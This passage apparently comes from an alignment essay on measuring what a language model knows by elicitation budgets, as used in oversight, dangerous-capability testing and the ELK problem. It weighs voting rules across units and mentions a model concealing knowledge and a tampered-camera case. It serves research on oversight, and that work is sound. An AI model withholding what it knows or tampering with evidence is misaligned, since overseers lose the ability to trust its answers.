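- **Oversight:** an overseer with ten hours to review a decision needs to know what those ten hours can elicit.
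- **Accusations of withholding:** the relevant limit is the compute the model had when it answered. A model that would have had to ask itself 10,000 forward questions didn't conceal B's child by failing to name the child in a 100-token reply.

The budget can also depend on which mistake would be worse. Someone who wants to avoid false accusations should set a low budget, so that only easily elicited answers count as known. A developer looking for dangerous abilities should set a high one, because missing an ability may be worse than overestimating the model.

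The objection is that what a model knows then depends on who is asking. A laboratory with 300 labels could find that a model knows how a lock works, while a student with 50 could find that it doesn't. Stalnaker raises the same difficulty about human knowledge. He wants an account of "what the agent knows, even if the questions are not asked", and a limit based on answering questions doesn't obviously provide one.

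As with human hours, a defender of the rule can treat the laboratory's and the student's verdicts as claims about what each can access, but must then give up the idea that there is a single fact about what the model knows. This matters little for decisions about releasing weights or planning oversight. The ELK condition is harder to restate in terms of access, because it concerns what the model knows when it answers, regardless of who is asking.

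Developers could also abuse use-based budgets. A developer accused of releasing a model that knew something dangerous could argue afterwards for a budget of 50 labels instead of 300. Fixing the purpose, unit and budget before the test would prevent this, especially if someone other than the developer chose them.

### Requiring several units to agree

Counting an answer as known only if it passes under several units also reduces dependence on one arbitrary limit. A simple majority doesn't work, though. In the table, factoring passes under four of the six units and suppressed exam answers pass under three, so a majority rule would count the factors as known but not the exam answers the model used to give.

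Taking a vote among the rules gives wrong results because the rules aren't independent. The rules based on labels, bits and hours don't count running time, so one slow program passes all three. Company facts taught from documents would pass four rules, those based on labels, compute per answer, hours and the share of pretraining. Adding more rules with the same weakness would only add votes for the wrong result.

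Requiring a case to pass all six rules is much stricter. Only the format case and the suppressed explanations qualify. The reversed facts fail one rule, the exam answers fail three, and the company facts fail all six when their answers are held out. Requiring only the compute-per-answer rule and the teaching rule gives nearly the same verdicts, but the exam answers pass. The weakness of this combination is that the teaching rule needs an estimate of how much it would take to get the answers without the model.

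The results also depend on whether one procedure has to meet every limit. Each cell in the table uses the procedure that needs the least of that unit. For factoring, the 340-bit program meets the limit on bits, and the quadratic sieve meets the limit on the share of pretraining. If the sieve takes 20,000 bits to write out, no single program in the example meets both. Requiring one procedure to meet all the limits is closer to what a user needs, since nobody can run the short program at the speed of the long one.

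Strict agreement excludes an answer that exceeds even one limit. The objects in the Game of Life example can exceed a limit on bits, and the tampered camera may exceed a limit on human hours if those hours include checking. In both cases, the model uses the information well but people struggle to get at it, and ELK is meant to recover this kind of knowledge.
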